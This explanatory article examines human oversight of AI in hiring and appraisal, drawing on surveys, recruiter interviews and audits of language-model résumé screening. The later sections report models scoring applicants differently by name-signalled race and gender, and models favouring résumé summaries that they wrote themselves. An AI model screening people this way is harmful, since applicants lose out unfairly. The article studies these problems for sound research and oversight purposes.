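# Human oversight of AI in hiring and performance reviews: which steps need human judgement

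## The steps of hiring and appraisal, and what counts as human review

Human oversight of AI in hiring and performance reviews means that a person checks, and can change, what software proposes about an applicant or employee before it takes effect. Employers use AI to write job adverts, find and rank candidates, run interviews, draft appraisals and select staff for dismissal. Some of this software is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which is trained on text and can write, summarise and score documents. Some is simpler, such as a rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence. Employers usually say that a person makes the final decision. How far that assurance can be relied on depends on the step and on what the person can see and do there.

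AI can play three roles in hiring and appraisal. It can draft or analyse, producing text or extracting facts for a person to use or discard. It can recommend, giving a score, a rank or a yes/no suggestion about someone, which a human may accept or reject. And it can decide, when its output takes effect without human judgement. The role depends more on how the employer uses the output than on the program. For example, a CV summary goes beyond analysis if the recruiter reads it instead of the CV.

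### From advert to offer

Hiring begins with a job advert. A language model can draft it from a few notes about the role, and other software can place it on job boards and social media. Nobody has applied yet, and a person can read the whole draft in a minute or two. But the wording and placement affect who applies, and later statistics don't include people who never saw the advert.

Some employers and agencies also search for candidates themselves. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, holds more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 a recommender system has shown its recruiters a list of suggested candidates for each vacancy before they begin their own search. The system predicts how well the text of each CV matches the text of the advert and lists the candidates with the highest scores. Recruiters may ignore the list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of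 these vacancies and found that a recruiter views about 106 CVs and contacts about 23 people for each vacancy.

The next step is résumé screening, which sorts the people who applied. Software first parses each résumé into fields such as employer, dates and qualifications. It may then compare those fields, or the whole text, with the advert and return a score. Parsing is a form of analysis, while the score is a recommendation. When several hundred people apply, the score is often all that anyone looks at for most of them.

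AI's role in an interview may be limited to scheduling it, suggesting questions and writing up the answers. AI may also score a video recording or conduct the interview as a chatbot. Many employers prefer a structured interview, in which every applicant is asked the same job-related questions and scored on the same scale. A chatbot can easily follow such a script, but this does not show that it scores the answers well.

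Finally, someone compares the finalists, sets the pay and makes an offer. AI can lay the interview notes side by side, draft the offer letter or recommend a finalist. By this stage there are few enough candidates for a person to read everything, which is seldom true at screening.

### From goals to dismissal

Appraisal concerns people the employer already knows. It starts with goals for the coming period, which a language model can draft from a job description. The next step is feedback, where AI can turn a manager's rough notes into paragraphs or summarise colleagues' comments. Using AI for drafting is riskier here than in a job advert, because a draft appraisal contains a judgement of someone, and a busy manager may correct the grammar without reconsidering that judgement.

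The next step is the rating, which software can propose by counting sales, calls or deliveries. The OECD uses the term "algorithmic management" for these and other tools that automate or support managers' tasks. In Germany, Bitkom, an association of digital companies, found that 12% of 602 firms were using AI to assess work performance in spring 2026. Employers then use ratings in decisions on pay and promotion, where software can also compare salaries or suggest whom to promote. The last step is dismissal, for which software can flag staff whose figures fall below a threshold. Where the work runs through an app, blocking a worker's account may amount to dismissal.

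### How many employers use AI in hiring

Much of what circulates on this question comes from companies that sell the software. The most useful official survey is Swiss. For AMOSA's *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), a labour-market observatory run by a group of cantons asked 663 employers about their practice in November and December 2025. All had at least ten staff and had recruited in the past year. Only 13% used AI in recruiting, though among employers with 250 or more staff the share was nearly a quarter. By task, the shares of all employers were:

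| Task | Employers using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Writing or improving adverts | 10.9% |
| Publishing adverts | 4.1% |
| Preparing or evaluating interviews | 3.8% |
| Screening applications | 3.6% |
| Communicating with applicants | 2.4% |
| Supporting the decision | 1.5% |

The employers came from the contact lists of cantonal employment offices and are not a representative sample, but a German survey found fairly similar results. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute, ran that survey with the staffing firm Randstad, which has a commercial interest in recruiting. In the third quarter of 2025, 538 HR managers answered. Among firms that use AI in recruiting, 70% use it to write adverts, 33% to analyse CVs or questionnaires, 31% to make a preselection and 6% to hold interviews by chatbot (Randstad, 2025). The 3.6% of Swiss employers that use AI for screening are about 28% of those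 that use AI at all, which is close to the German 31%.

SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, reports a much higher figure. It polled its own research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. These figures call for caution because SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, which found that only 18% of US firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting by employment raises that to 32%, so large employers explain part of the gap. They don't explain all of it, because 33% of SHRM's small organisations (fewer than 100 staff) also reported using AI in HR. HR staff on a research panel probably work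 for organisations that are more eager than most to adopt AI, or count more things as adoption.

In late 2025, most employers in the Swiss sample still hired without AI, and those that used it mostly did so to write adverts. The share of employers using AI may understate how often applicants encounter it, because large employers use it more and receive more applications. Applicants have also adopted AI faster. AMOSA surveyed 5,787 registered job-seekers, and 65% had used AI in their search. Employers guessed that 39% of the applications they received were at least partly AI-made, and about half of those who receive such applications found that the documents look increasingly alike. A screening tool may therefore be scoring text that another model wrote, and a person reading the same file has no more information about the applicant than the tool does.

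### When a recommendation becomes a decision

Suppose 350 people apply for a set of similar posts. A tool ranks them all, and the recruiter opens only the top 90 files because there is no time to read more. The other 260 applicants are rejected because of their rank, without anyone considering them, even though the tool officially only recommends and the recruiter is free to open any file.

In any large search, recruiters leave most CVs unread, with or without AI. A Jobindex recruiter who views 106 CVs out of 180,000 has seen about one in 1,700. AI changes which CVs appear at the top, and the recruiter judges only those.

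The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. It took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers volunteered and the ICO audited none of them, so the finding doesn't show what proportion of employers do this. The ICO also expects employers who involve a person to do so consistently for all candidates at a given stage, so a recruiter who reads only the top 90 files does not meet that expectation.

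Human review therefore has to mean that a person examines an AI output and has the information, time and authority to change it before it affects anyone. Having a recruiter somewhere in the process is not enough. The recruiter in the example lacks time, and a recruiter who sees a score of 62 with no reasons for it lacks information.

A reviewer's lack of authority is harder to spot. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes reviewers who have the formal power to override the AI's recommendation but do not use it. They may fear blame if the recommendation later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex data. Sometimes the power is missing altogether. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades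 in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it.

The EDPS also cites police in Durham, who from 2017 used a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should design its safeguards as if the system were deciding alone. This is design advice, and European law has a separate test of human involvement.

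However, frequent agreement with a tool proves little by itself, because officers who weigh each case and conclude that a good tool is right leave the same record as officers who agree without thinking.

### What a reviewer can get wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI's suggested classification. The radiologists' accuracy fell markedly when the suggestion was wrong, even among the experienced ones.

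Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Recruiters seem susceptible to it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, whose work Kaya and Bogers summarise, found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI. This preference is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only where the AI's advice was better.

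Since both failings exist, an employer cannot judge a reviewer by the number of overrides. Suppose a tool gives the right yes or no for 80 applicants out of 100, and a reviewer reverses ten of its answers. If seven of those ten were mistakes, 84 decisions end up right. If only three were, 76 do, and the review has made the results worse. The employer therefore needs evidence of how accurate the tool is alone and how much the reviewer improves or worsens its results. The EDPS warns against assuming that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone, because human bias can make the machine's decisions less consistent and the machine's speed can leave the person no time to think.

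### Measuring differences between groups

Being right about individuals is one standard. Another is how a step treats groups, and here the usual measure is simple. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step. If the top 90 files in the example belong to 60 of the 200 men and 30 of the 150 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

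20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. To reach 0.8 here, 36 women would have had to advance instead of 30. Kaya and Bogers treat the threshold as a rule of thumb that may not suit Europe. The ratio also changes sharply when numbers are small. If 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women advance, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more woman would raise it to 0.89.

A low ratio does not show that the tool treated equally good applicants differently, because more of the men may have had a qualification that the job requires, so Kaya and Bogers use a version of the measure that takes qualifications into account. A high ratio does not show that the tool picked good people either, since a lottery would also score close to 1.

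Even a fair-minded reviewer may do little to change the ratio. If the recruiter reads the 90 files and invites exactly half of the men and half of the women, 30 men and 15 women are invited. That is 15% of the men who applied and 10% of the women, so the ratio is still 0.67. To undo the imbalance, the recruiter would have to favour women among the 90 or go back to the unread files. Small differences also multiply from step to step. Three steps with a ratio of 0.9 each, always against the same group, would raise no warning individually but would leave an overall ratio of 0.73.

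### The applicant nobody misses

An employer can't fully measure how often its tool is wrong, because it sees how its hires perform but not how the applicants the tool ranked low would have performed. Suppose it hires ten of the 350 applicants and eight do well. It doesn't know how many of the other 340 would have done as well, and the number could be five or a hundred.

The gap can carry over into the tool's training data. Kaya and Bogers explain that at Jobindex, contacted candidates can say whether the job suited them; about 15% respond positively, 14% negatively and the rest not at all. The company trained its recommender on those responses. A suitable candidate whom no recruiter contacts sends no response, so the data doesn't show that leaving them out was a mistake. Jobindex also doesn't learn who got the job.

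Employees are better placed than applicants to notice and challenge an unfair result. An employee with an unfair rating usually knows about it and can discuss it with colleagues or complain to a manager, whereas a rejected applicant rarely learns that a tool was involved, let alone where it ranked the application. Researchers can overcome part of this difficulty by making up résumés or appraisals, deciding the right answer for each in advance, and then testing how the tool, or the person using it, assesses them.

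## Tests of AI for drafting hiring material and analysing hiring data

Writing adverts is the most common use of AI in hiring, and advisers to employers tend to regard it as harmless. *Generative AI in Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, a guide from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, lists first drafts of job descriptions, structured interview guides and the analysis of survey comments among its "low-risk areas". In *Behavioral-Based Interview Questions*, the University of Michigan tells its managers to use AI to draft and organise material but not to assess candidates, and holds them responsible for the final questions and criteria.

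The reasoning is sensible, since a draft is short enough to check and affects nobody until someone uses it. But the check works only if the manager reads the draft and knows what a good question looks like.

### What makes an interview predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the average validity of structured interviews at 0.42, the highest of all the methods they compared. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, averaged 0.19. Years of job experience was near the bottom, at 0.07.

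Job knowledge tests and samples of the actual work also did well. Sackett and colleagues conclude from this that it is worthwhile to study the job carefully and then test people on parts of it, directly or with "tell me about a time when" questions. General measures of personality or ability predict less well on average.

The validity of structured interviews varies widely around the average. In about one setting in ten, it is below 0.18, which is no better than that of an ordinary unstructured interview. A language model can produce numbered questions and a five-point scale in seconds, but questions in this format may not sample the work the job involves.

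### Two tests of AI-written questions

Monash University in Australia has used AI-drafted questions with real applicants, in medical school admissions rather than hiring, but in a structured interview. Applicants visit a series of short stations, each with a scenario and five questions, and an interviewer marks each answer from 0 to 4. *AI-Generated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Stations for Medical School Admissions* (Hamila, 2026) compared 17 stations drafted by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 39 that staff had developed without it. The data covered 824 applicants and 4,897 station visits. The prompt asked for a scenario, notes for the interviewer, five questions and a description of an excellent answer to each. Two staff members independently reviewed every draft for relevance, clarity and bias, and two senior academics had to agree before anyone used it.

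Hamila measured whether an applicant's five marks within a station tend to rise and fall together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha that normally runs from 0 to 1. The AI-drafted stations averaged 0.82 and the others 0.81, which is no real difference. One AI-drafted station was too easy, with an average mark of 17.3 out of 20, and staff wrote the least consistent station, which scored 0.39.

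This is good evidence for AI drafting followed by expert review, but little evidence about the drafts before the experts revised them. Alpha is also a modest standard, because five questions that all reward fluent talkers would score well on it. The study did not follow applicants into their training or careers, so it has no validity figure to compare with the 0.42.

In *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025) of the American Institutes for Research tested unrevised AI drafts. They had ChatGPT-4 write 135 statements for the kind of personality tests employers give to candidates, covering learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation. They then gave 686 people a mix of these and 126 human-written statements from published tests. Four researchers also read the AI's statements and judged that about 20% were unrelated to the trait in question.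 Many others were near-duplicates. Demographic groups responded differently to a much larger proportion of the AI's statements than of the human-written ones.

After screening, the final tests kept 31 AI statements and 34 human ones, with similar reliability (0.83 to 0.92 for AI, 0.88 to 0.92 for humans). The comparison favoured the human statements, because Belwalkar and colleagues chose ones that had already proved reliable. Most important for reviewers, participants could not tell which statements came from the AI. Someone who skims a draft for wording that sounds wrong will probably miss the fifth of statements that are off target. AIR's *Using Generative AI for Item Development* (2025), a follow-up on the project's lessons, advises test-writers to establish how well researched a trait is before they ask a model to write about it.

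### Checking five draft questions

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic needs a part-time receptionist. The job description is short: greet patients, book appointments in the clinic's software (training given), take card payments, and deal with people annoyed when appointments run late. The rota includes one Saturday morning in three. The manager gives this to a language model and asks for interview questions. In *Interview questions with AI*, Arizona State University advises managers to start from a clear job description because the output depends on the input. The five questions below are invented, but a model could plausibly draft them.

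| Draft question | Relevant to the job? | Lawful? | Scorable answer? | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me about a time you dealt with someone who was angry about a delay. | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a guide | Keep |
| How many years have you used scheduling software? | No, the clinic gives training | Probably | Yes | Delete |
| Do you have children or other commitments that would affect Saturday work? | Only the Saturdays | Discriminatory | No | Ask everyone: "Can you work one Saturday morning in three?" |
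| How confident do you feel about taking card payments? | Partly | Yes, if everyone gets it | No, it measures self-assurance | Ask: "The card machine's total is £40 below the day's bills. What do you do?" |
| Where do you see yourself in five years? | No | Usually | No | Delete |

The reviewer also has to check the scoring guide. For the question about an angry customer, a usable guide might give 0 to an applicant who has no example or blames the customer, 2 to one who apologised and explained the delay, and 4 to one who also offered a new time and made sure the customer was happy with it. A draft guide that gives full marks for "communicates clearly and confidently" would reward applicants for speaking well, regardless of how they handled the customer.

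Of the discriminatory questions an AI might ask in a job interview, those about children are the easiest to spot and perhaps the least likely to appear. Meo's *Detecting a desperate treatment of genders in job interviews* reports on a master's thesis in which ChatGPT played the recruiter in 60 simulated interviews in Italian, half with male and half with female candidates. ChatGPT asked nothing openly unlawful, and when the researchers raised questions about family and motherhood, it correctly identified them as discriminatory. However, three of the 30 women and none of the men were asked how they would handle messy data in a hypothetical situation, which Meo reads as doubt about women's practical experience. This is weak evidence, because if three such questions fell at random among the 60 interviews, all three would go to the same sex about 24% of the time. In any case, an employer can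 remove the risk of unequal questions by approving one list and using it for every candidate.

The question about scheduling software is more dangerous because it sounds professional and passes two of the three checks, since it is easy to score and probably lawful. Only a reviewer who rereads the job description will see that the clinic never asked for this experience. Sackett and colleagues also found that years of experience predict very little about job performance.

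### Adverts written from a sentence or two

The largest test of AI drafting in hiring took place on an online marketplace for freelance work. In June and July 2023, the site offered a random selection of newly registered employers a first draft of their job post. Employers who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) found that employers with this offer were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. However, the number of hires did not rise. MIT Sloan's article *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which offsets the increase in posts (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01).

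Wiles and Horton give two reasons. Easy drafting attracted employers who were not serious about hiring, and the posts became more generic. Jobseekers spent time applying for jobs that nobody would get, and Wiles and Horton estimate that the resulting losses per post were six times what employers saved.

*More, but Worse* (2024), Wiles and Horton's earlier draft, gives an example of the second effect. An employer wanted someone to make an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business media. The AI's version repeated this and added a list of required skills: strong knowledge of Excel, the ability to work with large data sets, research skills, attention to detail and time management. The employer had not mentioned time management or said that the data set was large. The post still lacked facts a freelancer would need to name a price, such as how many publications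 were on the list.

The site asked employers to review the AI's draft and make it their own. About 75% of the employers who were offered a draft took it, and most of them changed nothing. The site also had a button for adding more detail, which employers used on 2% of posts.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a first-time employer hiring a freelancer for a small task has less reason to take care than an HR department filling a permanent post. Current models write better and may prompt the employer for missing details. But if the employer hasn't said how many publications are on their list, any model has to prompt for the number, leave a gap or fill in something plausible, and an employer in a hurry will accept any of the three.

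Wording may also influence who applies. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni, classified 836 GPT-written adverts by whether their vocabulary was typically male or female, and found 78.5% male-coded and 7.9% female-coded. The method is crude, since it counts "analytical" as male even where the job consists of analysis, and the percentages don't show whether any woman was put off. Some evidence suggests that an advert's wording also matters after people have applied. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi, which found that adverts in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this emphasis when it evaluated candidates.

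### A criterion nobody chose

The clinic's manager might overlook the question about scheduling software, and the model might also have written "two years' experience with scheduling software" into the advert. Some people who would have been good receptionists would read that line and not apply. A screening tool would then compare the remaining résumés with the advert and rank those without the experience lower. In the interview guide, the experience would be worth up to four points, alongside four criteria that the manager did want.

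Two candidates, Amina and Ben, reach the final stage. Amina scores 3 on each of the four real criteria and 0 on software, for a total of 12. Ben scores 3, 3, 2 and 2 on the real criteria and 4 on software, for a total of 14, so he gets the job. Without the extra software criterion, Amina would have won 12 to 10. The manager met both candidates, marked their answers and made the choice, and would sincerely say that AI had only helped with the paperwork.

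For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. The recruiters worked in eight sectors, from healthcare to publishing, and used tools ranging from ChatGPT to specialised software that takes notes in job interviews. Each research interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers encouraged participants to recount their most recent hire.

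Nearly all felt that they alone controlled their decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. A director of recruitment with 27 years' experience insisted that his firm made no real decisions with AI. He also said that Gemini, Google's model, transcribed his team's conversations with hiring managers, and that AI then used the transcripts to help produce the interview questions and rubrics (scoring guides), which left the team little to do. His staff once used a rubric without checking it. It contained a criterion that should not have been there, and the candidates' rankings came out wrong. He said nobody noticed the criterion because it was seventh on the list, neither first nor last.

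Interview summaries raise a similar problem. One recruiter has an AI tool summarise each candidate's answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but it is "very uncommon" for anyone to look at it. Another recruiter copies the AI's summary of a candidate's experience into the scorecard. If the tool leaves out a candidate's best answer, a hiring manager who reads only the summary cannot give credit for it and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

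One senior recruiter still felt in control even though an AI agent was doing much more than drafting, because she had told it what to do and remained responsible for the result. She said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% of applicants whom the agent had approved.

Surati and colleagues conclude that generative AI has become an "invisible architect" of hiring. It supplies the criteria and much of the information people use to decide, and they overlook its influence because each piece looks like low-level work. The researchers also warn that recruiters, particularly junior ones, are losing skills. A participant with one year's experience worried that she might one day be unable to do her job without ChatGPT. The researchers propose, among other things, that recruiters state their own reasoning before they see the AI's output.

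It is unknown how common these practices are. The researchers approached 560 people through LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found three more through personal contacts and referrals. Participants spoke from memory, and three of the 22 withheld details because of company policy. The researchers did not compare any summary with its transcript, so the study gives no error rate. It does document a habit of leaving AI text unchecked, and data from the freelance marketplace, which cover far more employers and record every edit, suggest the same habit.

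### Small numbers in applicant data

Employers also ask AI to analyse their records, for instance to find out whether men and women pass a step at different rates. The sums are easy, and the trouble usually lies in how much the result can bear. The table shows how far one or two more women move the impact ratio in a small group and in a large one:

| Who advances | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
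| 6 of 20 men, 3 of 15 women | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 6 of 20 men, 4 of 15 women | 30% | 27% | 0.89 |
| 6 of 20 men, 5 of 15 women | 30% | 33% | 0.90, with men now behind |
| 60 of 200 men, 30 of 150 women | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 60 of 200 men, 31 of 150 women | 30% | 21% | 0.69 |

If an employer selects six of 20 men and three of 15 women, the women's selection rate is 0.67 times the men's, below the 0.8 warning line. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio above 0.8. If the employer instead selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women, the ratio is the same, but one more woman would barely change it. If the employer drew nine names at random from the smaller group, three or fewer would be women about 39% of the time. If it drew 90 names at random from the larger group, 30 or fewer would be women only about 2% of the time. A ratio of 0.67 is therefore close to meaningless in the small group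 but a good reason to investigate in the large one.

When a model outputs "women advance at two-thirds the rate of men, below the 0.8 threshold", its calculation is correct in both cases, but the manager also needs to see the counts. The manager should be equally wary of a ratio above the threshold, because 0.89 from 35 people does not prove fairness. Hamila similarly flagged every station at Monash that fewer than 50 applicants had taken, including the one with the alpha of 0.39, which had only 18 applicants.

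### What to recompute and what to trace

A person should recompute any rate, ratio or average that will influence a decision, starting from the raw counts. This takes minutes in a spreadsheet and catches errors that a careful reader can miss. For example, after leaving out stations with fewer than 50 applicants, Hamila's paper gives the share of traditional stations in the top category as "37% (33/39)", but 33 out of 39 is 85%. A recount from the paper's list of stations gives 11 out of 30, which is 37%, so the percentage is right and the numbers in brackets are wrong. The person recounting also has to decide who belongs in the total, because applicants who withdrew or applied twice can shift a selection rate even when the arithmetic is correct.

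Statements about people can't be recalculated, so they need to be checked against their source. If a summary lists five years of managing large clients, someone should find the supporting passage in the transcript or résumé before the claim affects the candidate's score. Each requirement in a job advert should likewise be traceable to something the hiring manager asked for. When AI sorts staff survey comments into themes, a reviewer can open the comments under each theme to see whether "many employees" means 40 people or four. Checking the claims in a summary will not reveal what it omits, so it is worth reading the whole transcript for finalists.

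Both checks can miss some errors. An employer might ask a model whether interview scores predict performance, but the data cover only the people the employer hired, whose scores usually span a narrower range than those of all applicants. This makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers have a standard formula to correct for this, but Sackett and colleagues showed that the field had long applied large corrections to studies of existing staff, where the narrowing is usually small. Partly for that reason, the accepted validity of unstructured interviews was 0.38, twice the current estimate. Recalculating would not have revealed the mistake, because the formula itself was correct. Finding it required asking how the people in each study had been selected.

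## Audits of language models that score applicants

To test a screening tool, researchers give it two made-up applications that differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's name, and check whether the scores differ. An audit repeats this over thousands of applications.

### How a model scores a résumé

One method works like a search engine. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, compare the job advert to a search query and the résumés to the documents it searches. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The software then compares the advert's vector with each résumé's, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the two vectors'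 lengths. Real vectors hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the sum. If the advert is (3, 4), résumé A is (4, 3) and résumé B is (5, 0), each has length 5, and the scores are:

A: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

B: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.60

A ranks first. No single number in a real vector represents experience or qualifications, so a recruiter who sees scores of 0.96 and 0.60 can't trace the difference to a line in either résumé. The applicant's name is part of the text, so changing it changes the vector a little.

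In the other method, the software puts the job description and the résumé into a prompt, and the model returns a score out of 100, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates.

### Changing the name and nothing else

In 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that made-up applications with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs across about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, answering yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

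Only the pairs that get two different answers carry any information about bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, produced 1,396 of them. The White-named candidate got the yes in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap that a later field experiment found among big American employers. Yet a recruiter checking GPT-3.5's answers would almost certainly not have noticed it. About 94% of pairs got the same answer under both names, and a recruiter sees only one application from each pair, so they can't tell whether a rejected applicant would have passed under another name. Among 150 Black applicants, a gap of this size would mean about three fewer phone calls, too few to distinguish from chance.

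### Audits that disagree

The best-known audit, an early one, is *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). Wilson and Caliskan put 80 different names on each of 554 résumés and had three vector-based models rank them for real job adverts in nine occupations. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, to see whether any group was over-represented in the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names came out ahead of Black men's in every comparison.

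The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it doesn't measure how many résumés lost out or by how much. It also depended on the choice of names. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models were therefore responding at least partly to how common a name was. That can still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but it makes the 85.1% a poor measure of racial bias alone.

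In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés out of 100. They generated the résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work history, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, and gave each a name that signalled race and gender. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five models favoured women and most marked down Black men.

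A score difference of a third of a point matters at a cut-off. If an employer advances everyone who scores 80 or more, about 35% of the résumés pass. Black women are 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men with similar records, and Black men are 1.4 percentage points less likely. An employer who checked only by race would miss most of this, because the gain for Black women nearly cancels the loss for Black men. Checking the impact ratio wouldn't help either, because it stays above 0.9 even between Black women and Black men.

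Newer models, by contrast, mostly favour Black names. Of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names over White ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. They tested 12 of these models on gender, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found that models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

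| Audit | Models | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 vector models | Rank by similarity | White names ahead, unless equally common | Men ahead |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later 4 more | Mark out of 100 | Black men behind, Black women ahead | Women ahead |
| Karvonen and Marks | Leading models of 2024–25 | Decide on an interview | Black candidates ahead | Women ahead |
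| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | White names ahead | Men ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models, 2024 to April 2026 | Yes or no | Black names ahead, or no gap | Women ahead, or no gap |

### Why the direction changes

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias after a model's initial training first overshot and then settled closer to neutral. That would fit the results for the OpenAI models they audited, but they did not test it. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5 appears in the table twice with opposite results on gender. An and colleagues gave it a job title and asked for a score, while Gao and colleagues gave it a vacancy and asked for a yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two audits of the same version of ChatGPT, where one found extensive gender and racial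 bias and the other found none.

The rest of the prompt matters too. Karvonen and Marks found their gaps when they added details a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Telling the model not to discriminate removed the bias in simpler tests but not in these.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the wording of the advert can also reverse a result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the effect of wording for Recruit, a Japanese recruitment company. They had six small models that anyone can download rate how well a job suited a candidate. Women got lower ratings when the advert used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. Non-White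 candidates got lower ratings when the advert used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The prompts stated the candidate's gender or race outright, which most résumés don't, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Still, an employer that lets AI write the advert may unknowingly influence the bias of its screening tool.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a later audit, cites work in which ties and the order of the candidates affected the results about as much as race and gender did. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of the model it uses, and would have to test its own prompt with its own adverts.

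### Models that choose their own writing

Audits can vary features other than names. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) varied whether a person or a language model wrote the résumé summary. They took 2,245 résumés that jobseekers wrote before language models were in wide use, removed the short summary at the top of each, and had a model write a new one of similar length from the rest of the résumé. They then gave the same model only the two summaries, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger.

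Xu and colleagues measure bias as the probability that a model picks its own summary over a human one, minus the probability that it picks the human one. For the five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the bias was 67% to 82% after controls for quality, which means they would pick their own summary over an equally good human one 84% to 91% of the time. Two smaller models showed much less bias (28% and 12%), and the smallest showed none.

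A language model may simply write better summaries than most jobseekers, so Xu and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of authorship from the effects of length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and closeness to the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people compare 30 pairs of summaries each without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 tended to choose their own summaries even when people judged the human-written one better.

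Much of the bias against human writing could be a bias towards the way language models write in general, rather than self-preference. When the choice was between two models' summaries, the effect was weaker and uneven, and GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage under either explanation.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, 30 times each. Every pool held two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. The model then chose four of the ten résumés. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. At 60%, they take about 2.5 of the four places on average, compared with two if the model had no bias. The gap was largest in sales and accounting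 and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

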